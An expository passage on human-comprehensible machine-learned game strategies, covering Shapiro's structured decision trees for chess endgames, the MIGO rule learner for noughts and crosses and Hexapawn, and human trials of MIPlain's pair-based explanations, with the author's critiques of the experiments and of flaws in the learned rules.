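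The harder endgame was king and pawn against king and rook, with the white pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and White to move. It has 209,718 legal positions, of which White wins 129,825. Shapiro found no discussion of this case in the chess books he consulted. The main question was what could delay the pawn, and the subproblems include a threat of checkmate, a check to the white king, and a *skewer*, in which the rook attacks the king and captures the piece behind it when the king moves away. Michie, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, gives the top-level rule in English. White wins if the black rook can be captured safely, or if none of these is true:

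- There is a simple delay to the pawn's promotion.
- A black piece controls the promotion square.
- White is in stalemate.
- Black has a good threat of a delayed skewer.

No database for this endgame existed when the work began, so all the labels came from people. Shapiro and two students at the University of Illinois, none of them strong players, built the first version in four weeks. Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then spent about six more weeks with Shapiro trying to break it with new examples. Shapiro saved each version and counted the errors once a database was ready:

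| Version | Examples so far | Positions misclassified |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| First, without Kopec | 101 | 1,918 |
| Second | 181 | 227 |
| Third | 261 | 69 |
| Fourth | 364 | 15 |

The first version was already right in 99.1% of positions. Checking the last version against the database exposed a mistake in the database. Its builders had overlooked a position in which White takes the rook, promotes the pawn, and stalemates Black.

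### The smaller tree was the unreadable one

For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 the simple attributes from all the subproblems at once, without the expert's division. He varied the settings and produced 128 unstructured trees for the pawn endgame and 50 for the rook endgame, all completely correct.

| | King and pawn against king | King and pawn against king and rook |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| Structured: number of trees | 6 | 9 |
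| Structured: examples needed | 60 | 61 |
| Unstructured: examples needed | 304 | 175 |
| Cheaper to run, on average | structured | unstructured, by 15.5% |

The example counts include only the positions ID3 needed to rebuild the final trees, so they are lower than the total number the experts supplied.

In the rook endgame, the nine structured trees have 108 nodes in total. (Gaines gives 122, but the sizes in the thesis add up to 108.) The unstructured trees averaged about 96 nodes, and the smallest had 83. Michie called the 83-node tree "an end-game theory for Martians" and useless to humans. It used the same expert vocabulary as the structured version, was just as accurate, and was smaller. So neither total size nor familiar concepts can explain why only the structured version was readable.

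The shape of Shapiro's small trees probably explains why people can read them. In nearly all of them, every test either settles the matter or leads to the next test, so the tree reads like a checklist. After five or six tests, a reader can answer a named question, such as whether there is a good delay because of a double attack. Shapiro concluded that people can handle trees with this linear form and at most about seven tests.

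Even so, a readable tree can have obscure attributes. In the pawn endgame, Shapiro and Niblett often altered an attribute to fix one misclassified position, and Shapiro admits that the results were "cumbersome and internally opaque". He considered the rook endgame more understandable because its attributes had to follow an expert's specifications. But one of them, "simpl" (for a very simple pattern), covers a stalemate, a delayed skewer and an endless series of checks, which a reader could not tell from the tree alone. Shapiro printed the attribute's code to show how hard it is to read.

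### A program that comments on its decisions

Shapiro followed a proposal by Michie and made the program print an explanation as it ran. The expert writes a question for each attribute and subproblem, and a text for each possible answer. Whenever the program evaluates an attribute, it prints the question and the text for the answer.

Take a position with the white king on g8, the pawn on a7, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4. If White promotes the pawn on a8, the rook goes to d8 and attacks both the king and the new queen. The queen can take the rook, but then the black king recaptures and White has nothing left to win with. The program's full commentary lists every test it made, most of which turned out not to matter. A condensed version, suggested by Ivan Bratko, keeps only the tests that decided the outcome. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

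- The black king controls the square where the rook will attack, it isn't in the rook's way, the new queen doesn't attack it, and the white king is on an edge but not on a8.
- There is therefore a good delay because of a double attack.
- There is therefore a simple delay to promotion.
- The position is therefore not won for White.

When the last 15 errors were found using the database, the full commentary let Shapiro see which attribute had given the wrong answer in each case, and he corrected them all in two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long.

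These comments are tied much more closely to the program's decisions than an explanation written afterwards, because each line appears only when the corresponding test runs. But a person wrote them, and nothing in the program checks that they describe the code correctly. The decisive test can also seem odd to a chess player. Shapiro had supplied an attribute for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other attributes already gave the right label in those positions. With the white king on a8 and pawn on a7, and the black king on c7 and rook on h8, White has been checkmated. The program correctly answered that White does not win, but the reason it gave was that the white king was blocking the pawn. That reason accurately described the program's test, but no chess player would accept it. Shapiro proposed letting experts set conditions on the trees, such as requiring them to include checkmate.

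### What evidence of understanding there was

Shapiro's thesis rates the brain-compatibility of the different methods as poor, good or excellent, but the ratings are his own. The main outside evidence is the preference of one chess master, Kopec, who had spent weeks helping to build the program. He saw three layouts of the commentary for a single position and preferred the condensed one. Shapiro also turned the comments into a teaching manual and wrote that it "could have value as a tutorial aid", but he didn't try it on students.

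He did learn the endgame himself, starting with no knowledge of it and ending up able to discuss its complexities with Kopec on equal terms. This is encouraging, but he had also spent ten weeks looking at positions, so it is impossible to tell how much the trees contributed. Michie later reported, without giving names or numbers, that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt its grasp of the endgame exceeded their own at every level. Nobody compared people who had studied the trees with people who had studied only the examples, a comparison that Michie's ultra-strong criterion would require a few years later.

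### Was the readability learned or supplied?

Shapiro tried to measure the expert's contribution. He took the 61 examples that were enough for a perfect structured solution and gave them to ID3 without the division into subproblems. The resulting 66 trees were right in only 72% of positions on average, when always answering "won" would be right in 62%. In terms of information, a person who knows only how often White wins is missing 0.959 bits per position. A perfect classifier supplies all of it, and these trees supplied 0.151 bits on average. Shapiro credited the difference to the expert's structure:

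$$\frac{0.959-0.151}{0.959}\approx 84\%$$

The figure applies only to those 61 examples and to ID3, which, as Shapiro notes, may cope worse with many attributes at once. It also excludes the attributes, which the experts supplied in both conditions.

Gaines concluded that the expert's knowledge was mainly in the choice of attributes, since the attributes already show which subproblem they belong to. He had given his own program, Induct, all 3,196 combinations of attribute values that occur in the rook endgame, with no information about the subproblems. Induct produces defaults with exceptions, and its solution had a very similar overall structure to Shapiro's, differing mostly in some rare positions. However, Gaines judged the readability of the result himself, and he wanted chess experts to examine the rare cases.

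The two findings are compatible. Shapiro's experts supplied the vocabulary and the divisions, while Gaines's rules, because of their form, recovered much of the division from the vocabulary and a complete set of data. In both cases people had named everything the solution refers to, and most of what makes the trees readable came from them. ID3 contributed the order of the tests and the way they combine. This mattered because, as Michie observed, experts could list what they needed to know about a position but could not say how they combined it.

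Stephen Muggleton tried to automate more of this. His program Duce divided the rook endgame into 13 subproblems, though Gaines reports that it needed 553 rules. A successor, CIGOL, could propose new concepts from raw positions. In a session that Michie and Hayes-Michie print, the user enters two positions that are illegal because the kings stand on neighbouring squares. CIGOL finds a useful relation that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, labels it "p39", and prompts the user for a better name. The user has to recognise what the relation means, and types "adjacent".

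## Rules learned for noughts and crosses and Hexapawn

Muggleton and Céline Hocquette later built MIGO (Meta-Interpretive Game Ordinator), a program that learns rules for playing games. Unlike CIGOL, it invents concepts without needing a person to name them. It also starts with hardly any vocabulary for the game. Its rule for winning noughts and crosses in two turns requires the reader to go through all of the opponent's replies. Muggleton and Hocquette also compared MIGO with MENACE, Q-learning and a deep Q-network on the same games, directly testing learned rules against learned numerical parameters.

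### What MIGO has before its first game

For MIGO, a position consists of the marks on the board and the player whose turn it is. The researchers supply three primitives:

- *move* holds between two positions if a legal move leads from the first to the second.
- *won* holds for a position in which a player has won.
- *drawn* holds for a position in which the game has ended in a draw.

Muggleton and Hocquette chose these as the minimum a person would expect to know before playing. MIGO has no concepts for a line, a corner or a threat, whereas Shapiro's experts had supplied concepts such as a skewer or a delayed promotion.

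The researchers also supply two rule templates, known as *metarules*:

$$P(A,B)\leftarrow Q(A,B),\ R(B)$$

$$P(A,B)\leftarrow Q(A,B),\ \text{not}\ R(B,C)$$

$A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for positions, and $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are placeholders for concepts. Under the first template, a move from $A$ to $B$ counts as $P$ if it counts as $Q$ and $B$ has the property $R$. Under the second, it counts as $P$ if it counts as $Q$ and no move the next player can make from $B$ to a position $C$ counts as $R$.

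MIGO fills the blanks by *meta-interpretive learning*, a form of ILP. The programming language Prolog answers a question by looking for a proof from its rules. A meta-interpreter is a program that carries out such proofs itself, so researchers can change the proof procedure. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015), in *Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog*, use a modified meta-interpreter to learn rules. It takes an example, such as a winning move, and tries to prove it from existing rules. If that fails, it fills in a template so that the proof succeeds, and keeps the result as a new rule.

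If the example is a move that finished a game, putting "win_1" for $P$, *move* for $Q$ and *won* for $R$ in the first template gives a rule for winning at once. MIGO then adds "win_1" to its vocabulary and can use it to fill blanks in later rules. It learns to win in one turn, then in two, then in three, building each stage on the one before.

### Which moves count as correct

After a win, MENACE adds beads for every move it made, including any bad moves that its opponent failed to punish. MIGO learns only from moves that must have been correct, which it can identify because it practises against a perfect opponent.

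Such an opponent never makes a mistake, so the minimax value of the game can't rise in the learner's favour. If the learner wins, it must have had a forced win from the start and kept it with every move, so all its moves were correct. In the earlier position, X is on 1 and 3 and O is on 2 and 9. If X plays 7, O blocks on 4 and X wins on 5, then 5 becomes an example of winning in one turn and 7 an example of winning in two.

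A draw is harder to interpret, because the learner may have missed a win. MIGO uses a drawn game only if its winning rules find no win from the starting position. If those rules are accurate, the starting position really was a draw, and every move by both players was correct. But early in training the winning rules are incomplete, and the researchers tried two ways of dealing with this:

- In *separated learning*, MIGO starts learning to draw only after its winning rules have stayed the same for a set number of games (ten in noughts and crosses, five in Hexapawn).
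- In *mixed learning*, it learns to win and draw together, and rechecks the drawn games whenever the winning rules change.

MIGO learns nothing from a defeat because it can't identify which move was the mistake. It therefore learns only from moves that a rule should accept.

### The winning rules in English

Hocquette and Muggleton print the rules that MIGO learned. The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program can find no proof. Ai and colleagues note that the rules get shorter if the reader substitutes one definition into another. The first rule below is shortened because the original checks twice that the position is won.

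| Rule | In English |
|:-|:-|
| `win_1(A,B) :- move(A,B), won(B).` | A move wins at once if it is legal and leads to a won position. |
| `safe(A,B) :- move(A,B), not(win_1(B,C)).` | A move is "safe" if it is legal and the opponent then has no move that wins at once. |
| `win_2(A,B) :- safe(A,B), not(safe(B,C)).` | A move wins in two turns if it is safe and the opponent then has no safe reply. |

This translation uses "safe" in place of MIGO's own name for the concept, "win_2_1_1". The same concept applies to both players because every move passes the turn. In plain English, win_2 means making a safe move that leaves the opponent with no safe move.

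The rule for winning in three turns has the same form as the rule for winning in two. The player makes a move after which the opponent cannot force a win within two turns and has no reply that stops the player from forcing one in that time.

When it plays, MIGO tries the winning rules in order, from the shortest win to the longest, and then the drawing rules.

### Counting lost results

Muggleton and Hocquette scored each program by *minimax regret*, the difference between the result it should have achieved and the result it got. Hocquette (2022), in *Efficient instance and hypothesis space revision in Meta-Interpretive Learning*, her doctoral thesis, counts a win as 2, a draw as 1 and a loss as 0. A program that draws from a position it could have won has a regret of 1. *Cumulative minimax regret* is the total over all games so far:

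$$R_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(v(s_i)-z_i\bigr)$$

Here $s_i$ is the starting position of game $i$, $v(s_i)$ is its minimax value on this scale, and $z_i$ is the actual result. Once a program plays perfectly, its total stops rising.

A game of noughts and crosses from the empty board would give the learner no chance to win against a perfect opponent. Each game therefore began after one move by each player, from a position chosen at random. Apart from rotations and reflections there are 12 such positions. The learner moves next, and can force a win in seven of them and a draw in the other five. A program that lost every game would have an average regret of

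$$\frac{7\times 2+5\times 1}{12}\approx 1.58$$

The second game was Hexapawn with one rule changed. In Gardner's version, a player who leaves the opponent without a legal move wins. Muggleton and Hocquette made this a draw. The three-by-three board then has five starting positions, two of them wins and three draws.

All the programs started from the same set of positions and faced the same opponent. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs for noughts and crosses and 40 for Hexapawn. Hocquette gives the approximate number of games each program needed before its regret levelled off:

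| | Noughts and crosses | Hexapawn, 3 by 3 |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| MIGO | 60 | 12 |
| MENACE or HER | over 200 | 38 |
| Q-learning | over 200 | 31 |
| Deep Q-network | over 200 | over 100 |

Mixed learning had lower regret than separated learning in both games, because it didn't waste the drawn games from the early period.

Working through the Hexapawn test's five starting positions by hand shows that the learner can win immediately in both winning positions by capturing a pawn on the far row. A program therefore only has to learn to take an immediate win in those two positions and to avoid losing in the other three.

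### Moving the rules to another game

MIGO's rules do not refer to squares or pawns, so the researchers only had to replace the definitions of the three primitives to move the rules from one game to another. After 100 games of Hexapawn, MIGO needed about 15 games instead of 60 to learn noughts and crosses. After 200 games of noughts and crosses, it needed about 25 games instead of 110 to learn Hexapawn on a four-by-four board.

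A Q-table could not transfer in this way, because each value belongs to a particular position in a particular game. MIGO's learned rules make its transfer less surprising. Winning in two turns means the same thing in both games, so after Hexapawn the program only has to add the rule for winning in three. It carries over a way of looking ahead, rather than any knowledge specific to pawns or to noughts and crosses.

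Looking ahead takes time. These are the average processor times for one game, in seconds, including the time spent learning:

| | Noughts and crosses | Hexapawn, 3 by 3 | Hexapawn, 4 by 4 |
|:-|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| MIGO, mixed learning | 0.15 | 0.0030 | 3.9 |
| MENACE or HER | 0.0015 | 0.00027 | not tested |
| Q-learning | 0.23 | 0.0019 | 0.27 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.24 | 0.017 | 0.21 |

Adding one row and one column to the Hexapawn board made MIGO about 1,300 times slower. On the small boards, it still reached good play in less total time than Q-learning or the deep Q-network because it needed fewer games. MIGO also needed fewer games than MENACE, but not necessarily less computing, since MENACE could have played 6,000 games of noughts and crosses in the roughly nine seconds MIGO took to play 60.

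### Was it a fair contest?

The biggest difference between the programs is what they were given beforehand. MIGO had the primitives *move* and *won*, so it could try out moves and replies before playing. The other programs had to estimate the value of moves from the results of games they had played. An ordinary search program with the same two primitives could look ahead to the end of every line, play both games perfectly from the start, and have zero regret without learning anything. Muggleton and Hocquette did not include such a program in their comparison. Their experiment therefore shows that MIGO quickly learned to search, and that this took fewer games than learning the values of moves without searching.

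Giving a learner the rules of the game in advance is reasonable when the aim is to match human learning, because people also know the rules before they play and a learner without them is at an artificial disadvantage. But if that learner then improves faster, we can't credit this to readable strategies alone.

The templates also helped, because the second one describes a move that leaves the opponent without a certain kind of reply, which is the form a forced win takes. MIGO still had to learn which concepts to put in the blanks, but it did not have to discover that rules of this form are useful.

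*Machine learning of Noughts-and-Crosses using MIL*, lun-ai's code page for MIGO's successor, describes a later rerun in which Q-learning and the deep Q-network could choose illegal moves. Each illegal move counted as a loss, with a regret of 2. MIGO can't choose an illegal move, because the supplied rule *move* generates only legal ones. Part of the gap in the rerun may therefore reflect how long the other programs took to learn which squares were free.

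All the programs in the 2019 experiment faced a perfect opponent, but only MIGO depended on one. Against a weaker player, a win would no longer prove that the winner's moves were correct, so MIGO could learn blunders as good moves. Q-learning and MENACE can practise against anyone, although they then learn what works against that opponent. For large games, no perfect opponent is available. Muggleton and Hocquette suggest that the program could instead practise against copies of itself.

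The settings of the other programs are another concern. Q-learning had an exploration rate of zero, so it never chose a move at random, but it still tried many new moves because untried moves kept their high starting values. The deep Q-network's exploration rate never fell below 0.1. If that rate also applied in the scored games, about one move in ten was random even at the end of training, and the network's regret would have kept rising however good its values were.

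Both Q-learners used published code that, according to Hocquette, its programmers had designed and tuned for noughts and crosses. The researchers used the same settings for the deep Q-network in Hexapawn, where it did worst of all, and they acknowledge that the settings may not have suited the game. The Hexapawn result is therefore weak evidence against deep Q-networks in general. The noughts and crosses result is stronger evidence because the settings were made for that game, but it still comes from one configuration of each program.

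### Reading the rules as a player

MIGO chooses its moves by executing the winning rules, so they are faithful to its play in a way that a commentary on a network can't be. They correctly define a winning move as one that leaves the opponent without an adequate reply. However, anyone who understands what it means to force a win already knows this, and the player still has to search for such a move.

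The amount of searching grows quickly. Suppose a player wants to check one candidate for a win in three turns from a starting position in noughts and crosses. There are six replies, then up to five moves, four replies and three final squares, which makes as many as

$$6\times5\times4\times3=360$$

sequences for a single candidate. The player can stop early in many of them, but few people would work this way. MIGO's longer rules are therefore outside the human window, like van Emden and Vellino's example of a chess program that only searches.

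Hocquette reaches a similar view in her thesis. She describes the learned strategy as a form of minimax search and says its negations and dependencies make it hard to understand, especially for longer wins. She adds that the strategy still offers insight into how the program chooses moves, which the numerical learners do not provide.

Muggleton and Hocquette write that MIGO extracts a notion of alignment from its knowledge of what winning is. If so, the notion is not in the printed rules. They refer to a won position without describing one, and lines of three appear only in the definition of *won*, which the researchers wrote. This omission lets the rules transfer between noughts and crosses and Hexapawn, but it also means they teach little about either game. A reader who wasn't told which game the rules were for could not work it out from the rules alone.

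### A win when the opponent has no reply

A reader can also check whether the rules are correct. Muggleton and Hocquette do not report the following problem, but a reader can deduce it from the rules they printed.

The rule win_2 can misclassify a draw as a win in two turns. If X fills the last empty square in noughts and crosses without completing a line, the game is a draw, but the move meets both of the rule's conditions. The move is safe, because O has no squares left and so can't win at once, and O has no safe reply, because O can't reply at all. The rule should also have required that the opponent can still move.

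This error does no harm in noughts and crosses when one square is empty, because the player has no choice of move. It carries over to win_3, which uses win_2. When X is to move with three squares left, win_3 counts every safe move as a win. But any safe move then guarantees at least a draw, and the shorter rules would already have found any real win.

Hexapawn is different, because a player can run out of moves while the opponent still has a choice. Number the rows from 1 to 3, letter the columns a to c, and let White move up the board. White starts by advancing the a-pawn and Black replies by advancing the b-pawn, which gives one of the five starting positions in the experiment. If White now advances the c-pawn, the board looks like this:

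| | a | b | c |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| **3** | Black | | Black |
| **2** | White | Black | White |
| **1** | | White | |

White pawns block all the black pawns, and Black has nothing to capture. This is a draw under the changed rules, but win_2 classifies White's move as a forced win. The move would have won under Gardner's original rules.

The mistake doesn't increase MIGO's regret here, because a draw is the best White can do against perfect play. It could matter against a weaker opponent, because blocking gives up a chance to win. White's only other move, capturing the pawn on b2 with the c-pawn, also leads to a draw if Black answers correctly, but two of Black's three replies lose.

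The harm could be greater on the four-by-four board. MIGO tries win_2 before win_3, so if it can leave the opponent without a move, it will do so and draw, even when another move would force a slower win.

More practice would not correct the rule. MIGO uses a drawn game only if its winning rules find no win from the starting position, and here win_2 finds one. As the method is described, MIGO would get no example from the game, even though the draw contradicts its prediction. Muggleton and Hocquette warn that a program without negative examples may *over-generalise*, meaning that its rules accept cases they should reject. They say this can be seen in the learned strategy but give no example, and win_2 seems to be one. The check covers only the printed rules, so the code around them could contain a safeguard.

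### The drawing rules accept losing moves

A more serious problem is that the longer drawing rules are redundant. Substituting the definitions into one another reduces both draw_1 and draw_2 to "make a safe move". Draw_3 and draw_4 can't be checked in the 2019 table because they use a concept it doesn't define. In the corrected version in Hocquette's thesis, both reduce to the condition for win_2. MIGO tries win_2 and draw_1 earlier, so the longer drawing rules never determine a move. The primitive *drawn* doesn't appear in any of the rules.

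All that remains of the drawing strategy is to stop the opponent from winning on the next turn, and this is not enough. Consider another of the starting positions, with X on 2, O on 1 and X to move:

| O | X | 3 |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

With perfect play this is a draw. O has only one mark and can't win on the next turn, so draw_1 accepts all seven empty squares. But if X plays 3, O can play 7 and threaten to complete the left column, so X has to block on 4. O then plays 9, which threatens both 7-8-9 and 1-5-9, and X can stop only one of them. MIGO may avoid this by luck, because its move depends on the order in which it tries the squares, but a person who learned from these rules how to draw the game would have no such order to follow.

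When MIGO is trying to draw, it doesn't look further ahead for its opponent's wins. Brooks's two-rule player had the same weakness and lost 18% of its games against a perfect opponent, but unlike MIGO, it also couldn't look further ahead for its own wins.

These errors could explain why, according to Hocquette, MIGO's strategy is "not exactly optimal" and its regret curve never becomes completely flat. In his tutorial answers in *Inductive Programming*, Muggleton calls the learned program "near-optimal". Whether the drawing rules are the cause would depend on the order of the moves in the code. Even so, it takes only a few minutes to find a losing move that the rules accept, and nobody could find one that quickly by reading the weights of a deep Q-network.

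### "Relatively easy to comprehend"

Muggleton and Hocquette call MIGO's rules "relatively easy to comprehend". Their evidence is that they could translate the rules into English. They did not ask anyone else to read the rules or to play after studying them, and they left for future work whether MIGO meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion. By Michie's criteria, the experiment shows strong learning, since MIGO improves with experience and produces symbolic hypotheses.

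Muggleton (2024) still lists the need to assess comprehensibility in his lecture *Game Strategy Induction*, although Ai and colleagues had already tested people on the rules of MIGO's successor, MIPlain. Those rules use the concept of a pair, which replaces much of the searching with counting, so the results can't show how well people would learn from MIGO's own rules.

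## Testing whether learned rules help people play

The method for testing MIPlain's rules on people came from an earlier trial on a simpler subject, family relations.

### A first test on family relations

In 2016, Muggleton and colleagues gave short Prolog programs to 78 students who already knew the language. Each program defined a relation such as "great-grandparent" or "ancestor" but called it "p", and the students answered seven questions about it. Those who worked out what "p" meant did much better. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name.

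Shortening a program did not reliably help. The definition of "great-grandparent" shrinks from eight rules to three if it can use a helper concept that amounts to "parent". The shorter definition raised scores only when all the names were unfamiliar and the students had not yet tried to name the relation, and even then the evidence was marginal (p = 0.09).

A second experiment, with 43 students, tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised "grandparent" as a chemistry problem, in which a pair of substances is "exothermic" if two reactions in a row lead from the first to the second. Metagol, an ILP system, learned the four rules for this concept from labelled examples. One group of 22 students had to work out the concept from the examples on their own, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions, then 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules.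 The second group saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33.

Comparing the two groups is fairer than comparing the first group's two tests, because that group had already practised on similar questions before its second test. The comparison between groups still shows a gain of 2.57 points. However, students could answer "don't know", and guessing at random on the five true-or-false questions would have earned an average of 2.5 points on those alone. Many of the students behind the low score of 1.76 probably declined to guess.

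Other researchers had already measured how well people use learned models in different formats. Muggleton and colleagues mention one study in which people did better with decision tables than with the other formats. Their own trial added a comparison with people who had only the examples.

### Counting pairs instead of searching

Ai and colleagues took this method to games in the study that introduced the pair rule. Their program, MIPlain, differs from MIGO in three main ways:

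- It also learns from games it has drawn or lost, which provide examples of moves that do not win.
- When several sets of rules fit the examples, it prefers the one that takes fewer steps to run.
- It has an extra primitive, *number_of_pairs*, which counts a player's pairs on the board.

MIPlain learns only how to win, and only as X when X starts. It has no rules for drawing. Its winning rules are as follows, with the helper concepts merged and *number_of_pairs* shortened to "pairs":

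| Rule | In English |
|:-|:-|
| `win_1(A,B) :- move(A,B), won(B).` | A move wins at once if it leads to a won position. |
| `win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), pairs(B,x,2), pairs(B,o,0).` | A move wins in two turns if X then has exactly two pairs and O has none. |
| `win_3(A,B) :- move(A,B), pairs(B,x,1), move(B,C), pairs(C,x,0), win_2(C,D).` | A move wins in three turns if X then has exactly one pair, and O has a reply that leaves X with no pair but with a move that wins in two. |

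The first rule is the same as MIGO's, and the second is the pair rule. The third describes a plan in which X makes one pair, O has to block it, and X then makes two at once. Suppose X has square 1, O has square 9 and it is X's turn. X plays 3, O blocks on 2, and X plays 7, which threatens to win on both 4 and 5.

### Noughts and crosses in disguise

Ai and colleagues first tried their explanations on ordinary noughts and crosses. They ran three trials, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through Mechanical Turk. None of the trials showed a consistent effect. The researchers think the adults already knew the game too well to improve much, and the pupils had limited attention and were overwhelmed by the information.

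They then designed the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks nothing like it. There are three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares. Of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses, the three islands can represent the rows, and five resources can represent the three columns and two diagonals. The territory for the centre square then has three resources, a corner has two, and the middle of an edge has one. Since the territories needed to win don't have to be in a straight line, they can appear in any arrangement.

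Participants learned the rules of the game, played once against a computer that moved at random, and then went through three stages:

1. *First test*: They chose a move in 15 positions. Five could be won at once, five in two turns and five in three.
2. *Training*: In nine positions, they chose between two moves and then saw which was right. One group also saw an explanation in words and pictures.
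3. *Second test*: They chose a move in 15 more positions, which were rotated or reflected versions of those in the first test.

The explanations followed MIPlain's rules. For a win in three turns, Ai and colleagues showed a correct first move with the comment that it obtained one pair, then the opponent's block, then a second move that obtained two pairs. They showed a wrong move alongside, with the comment "Not enough pair(s)".

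Both groups had learned what a pair was, and the game displayed a player's pairs in bold. The trial therefore tested whether explanations based on MIPlain's rules help people who already have the concept of a pair, not whether the concept itself helps. The measure was the explanatory effect defined earlier, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy with the examples alone.

### One benefit and one harm

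The main sample came from Mechanical Turk. Of 90 participants, the researchers analysed 58 whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group. Ai and colleagues found that:

- for wins in one turn, the explanations made no detectable difference
- for wins in two turns, the explained group did better on the second test (p = 0.028)
- for wins in three turns, the explained group did worse (p = 0.005)

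The harm is better supported than the benefit. With three categories to test, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The harm at three turns would still be significant, but the benefit at two turns would not. The nature of the harm is somewhat ambiguous, though, because the results section describes a fall in the explained group's own score, while the abstract says the group did worse than people who learned unaided. Only doing worse than unaided learners would be a negative explanatory effect as the study defines it.

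Finding no effect for wins in one turn is weak evidence that there was none. With 29 people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for a brief lesson.

A second sample, from a course at the University of Bamberg, was too small to be conclusive. Thirteen students took part, and some others left during the experiment. The analysis included only nine, seven who received explanations and two who did not. Their scores varied widely and showed no significant effect of the explanations.

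Some participants also had to explain six of their own moves in writing. The researchers rated an answer as high quality if it correctly described every concept in MIPlain's rule, in the right order, or connected the concepts by cause and effect. These are the numbers of high-quality answers:

| | Win in one | Win in two | Win in three |
|:-|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Online, examples only | 9 of 28 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 29 |
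| Online, with explanations | 8 of 24 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 29 |
| Students, examples only | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Students, with explanations | 9 of 12 | 9 of 23 | 0 of 19 |

Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's answers for wins in two turns. Almost all of the difference comes from the students, and it is based on nine people in one group and four in the other. The online groups did almost equally well.

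Nobody could state the rule for winning in three turns, but the students who received explanations chose correctly in 74% of the three-turn positions they were asked about. These moves were not typical, because the researchers preferred to ask about wrong and hesitant ones. Even so, people could evidently find winning moves without being able to give MIPlain's reasons. They may have had other reasons, which would have received lower ratings.

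### How half a rule can lose a won game

The researchers suggest that people learned only part of the longest rule, and that this made them play worse than if they had learned none of it. The trial did not test this account directly, but an example from noughts and crosses shows how it could happen. Take the position above again:

| X | 2 | 3 |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | O |

The explanation of a win in three turns begins with making one pair. A player who remembers only this has four squares to choose from, because 2, 3, 4 and 7 all make a pair. Squares 3 and 7 win, but 2 and 4 lose. If X plays 2, O blocks on 3 and threatens to complete 3-6-9, so X has to play 6. O then plays 7 and threatens both 3-5-7 and 7-8-9. Square 4 loses in the same way, by symmetry.

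The full rule excludes 2 and 4 because X cannmake two pairs after O blocks. To apply it, a player must imagine three moves and count pairs after each one. The rule for winning in two turns is much safer to remember because it involves only one move and two counts.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues account for the results with a *cognitive window*, which turns Michie's human window into two conditions that an explanation must meet.

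The first condition limits the complexity of the rules. The researchers treat a person as searching through possible sets of rules for one that fits, and assume that there is a limit to how many sets a given group of people can handle:

$$B=m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rule templates, $p$ is the number of primitives, $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and $n$ is the number of rules that everyone in the group can understand. If the learned rules belong to a space larger than this bound, the explanation should do harm. MIPlain has four templates, the researchers count two primitives, and each rule has at most two conditions, so the formula reduces to $32^n$. In this study, the bound therefore limits only the number of rules.

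The second condition is about how much work it takes to apply the rules, which the researchers estimate by counting the symbols a program handles while it answers a question. A board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square, and generating one legal move from it counts as 34. An explanation should help only if its rules take less work to apply than MIGO's, which were learned with as few primitives as possible.

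The results fit both conditions. In this table, the number of rules includes the helper concepts that MIPlain defined and any shorter rules that it reuses:

| | Number of rules | Cheaper to apply than MIGO's? | Effect online |
|:-|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Win in one | 1 | no | none detected |
| Win in two | 2 | yes | benefit |
| Win in three | 7 | yes | harm |

But the first condition was largely fitted to the data. The researchers state in general terms that rules beyond some limit should do harm. They got the actual limits, two rules for the online sample and four for the students, from the participants' written answers about the same game. Few online participants mentioned more than one of the four pair counts in the three-turn rule, and few students mentioned more than two. The researchers then used these limits to explain why the seven-rule strategy did harm. Any limit from two to six would have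 sorted the results the same way. A real test would be to take the limit from one game and use it to predict the effect of explanations in another.

The second condition is closer to a prediction, because the costs can be calculated without any data from people. It correctly implies that explaining how to win in one turn should not help, since MIPlain and MIGO have the same rule for this. But this test is easy to pass, because most people who know the rules of a game can see how to finish a line, and a small trial will often find no effect even when there is one.

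MIGO is also a doubtful choice for comparison. It has to search, whereas the people without explanations had learned about pairs and could see them in bold. They may have counted pairs too, and if so, the amount of computation MIGO needs greatly overstates the work they had to do.

It still seems reasonable that an explanation has to be short enough to learn and save the learner some work. But the study lacks independent evidence for where those limits lie.

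### Two pairs but only one threat

A reader can check MIPlain's rules as well as MIGO's. The rule for winning in two turns seems obviously right, since two pairs should mean two threats, and O can block only one. But both pairs may need the same square. Here X has just moved, and it is O's turn:

| X | 2 | X |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| O | X | 6 |
| O | X | O |

X has exactly two pairs, 1-2-3 and 2-5-8, and O has none, so the position meets the rule's condition for a forced win. But O blocks both lines by playing 2 and the game is a draw, which means the rule is false when read on its own.

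MIPlain avoids the error here if, like MIGO, it checks for an immediate win first. Two lines that share an empty square have no other square in common, so X's last move can have completed only one of the two pairs. The other pair was already on the board, so X could have won at once by playing 2. In every such position, the rule for winning in one turn applies before the faulty rule is tried. If there is no immediate win, the two pairs must need different squares, and the rule is correct.

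The rule for winning in three turns has a similar gap. It requires only that O has *some* reply that blocks the pair and lets X make two more. Suppose X has moved and it is O's turn in this position:

| X | O | 3 |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 4 | 5 | X |
| X | O | 9 |

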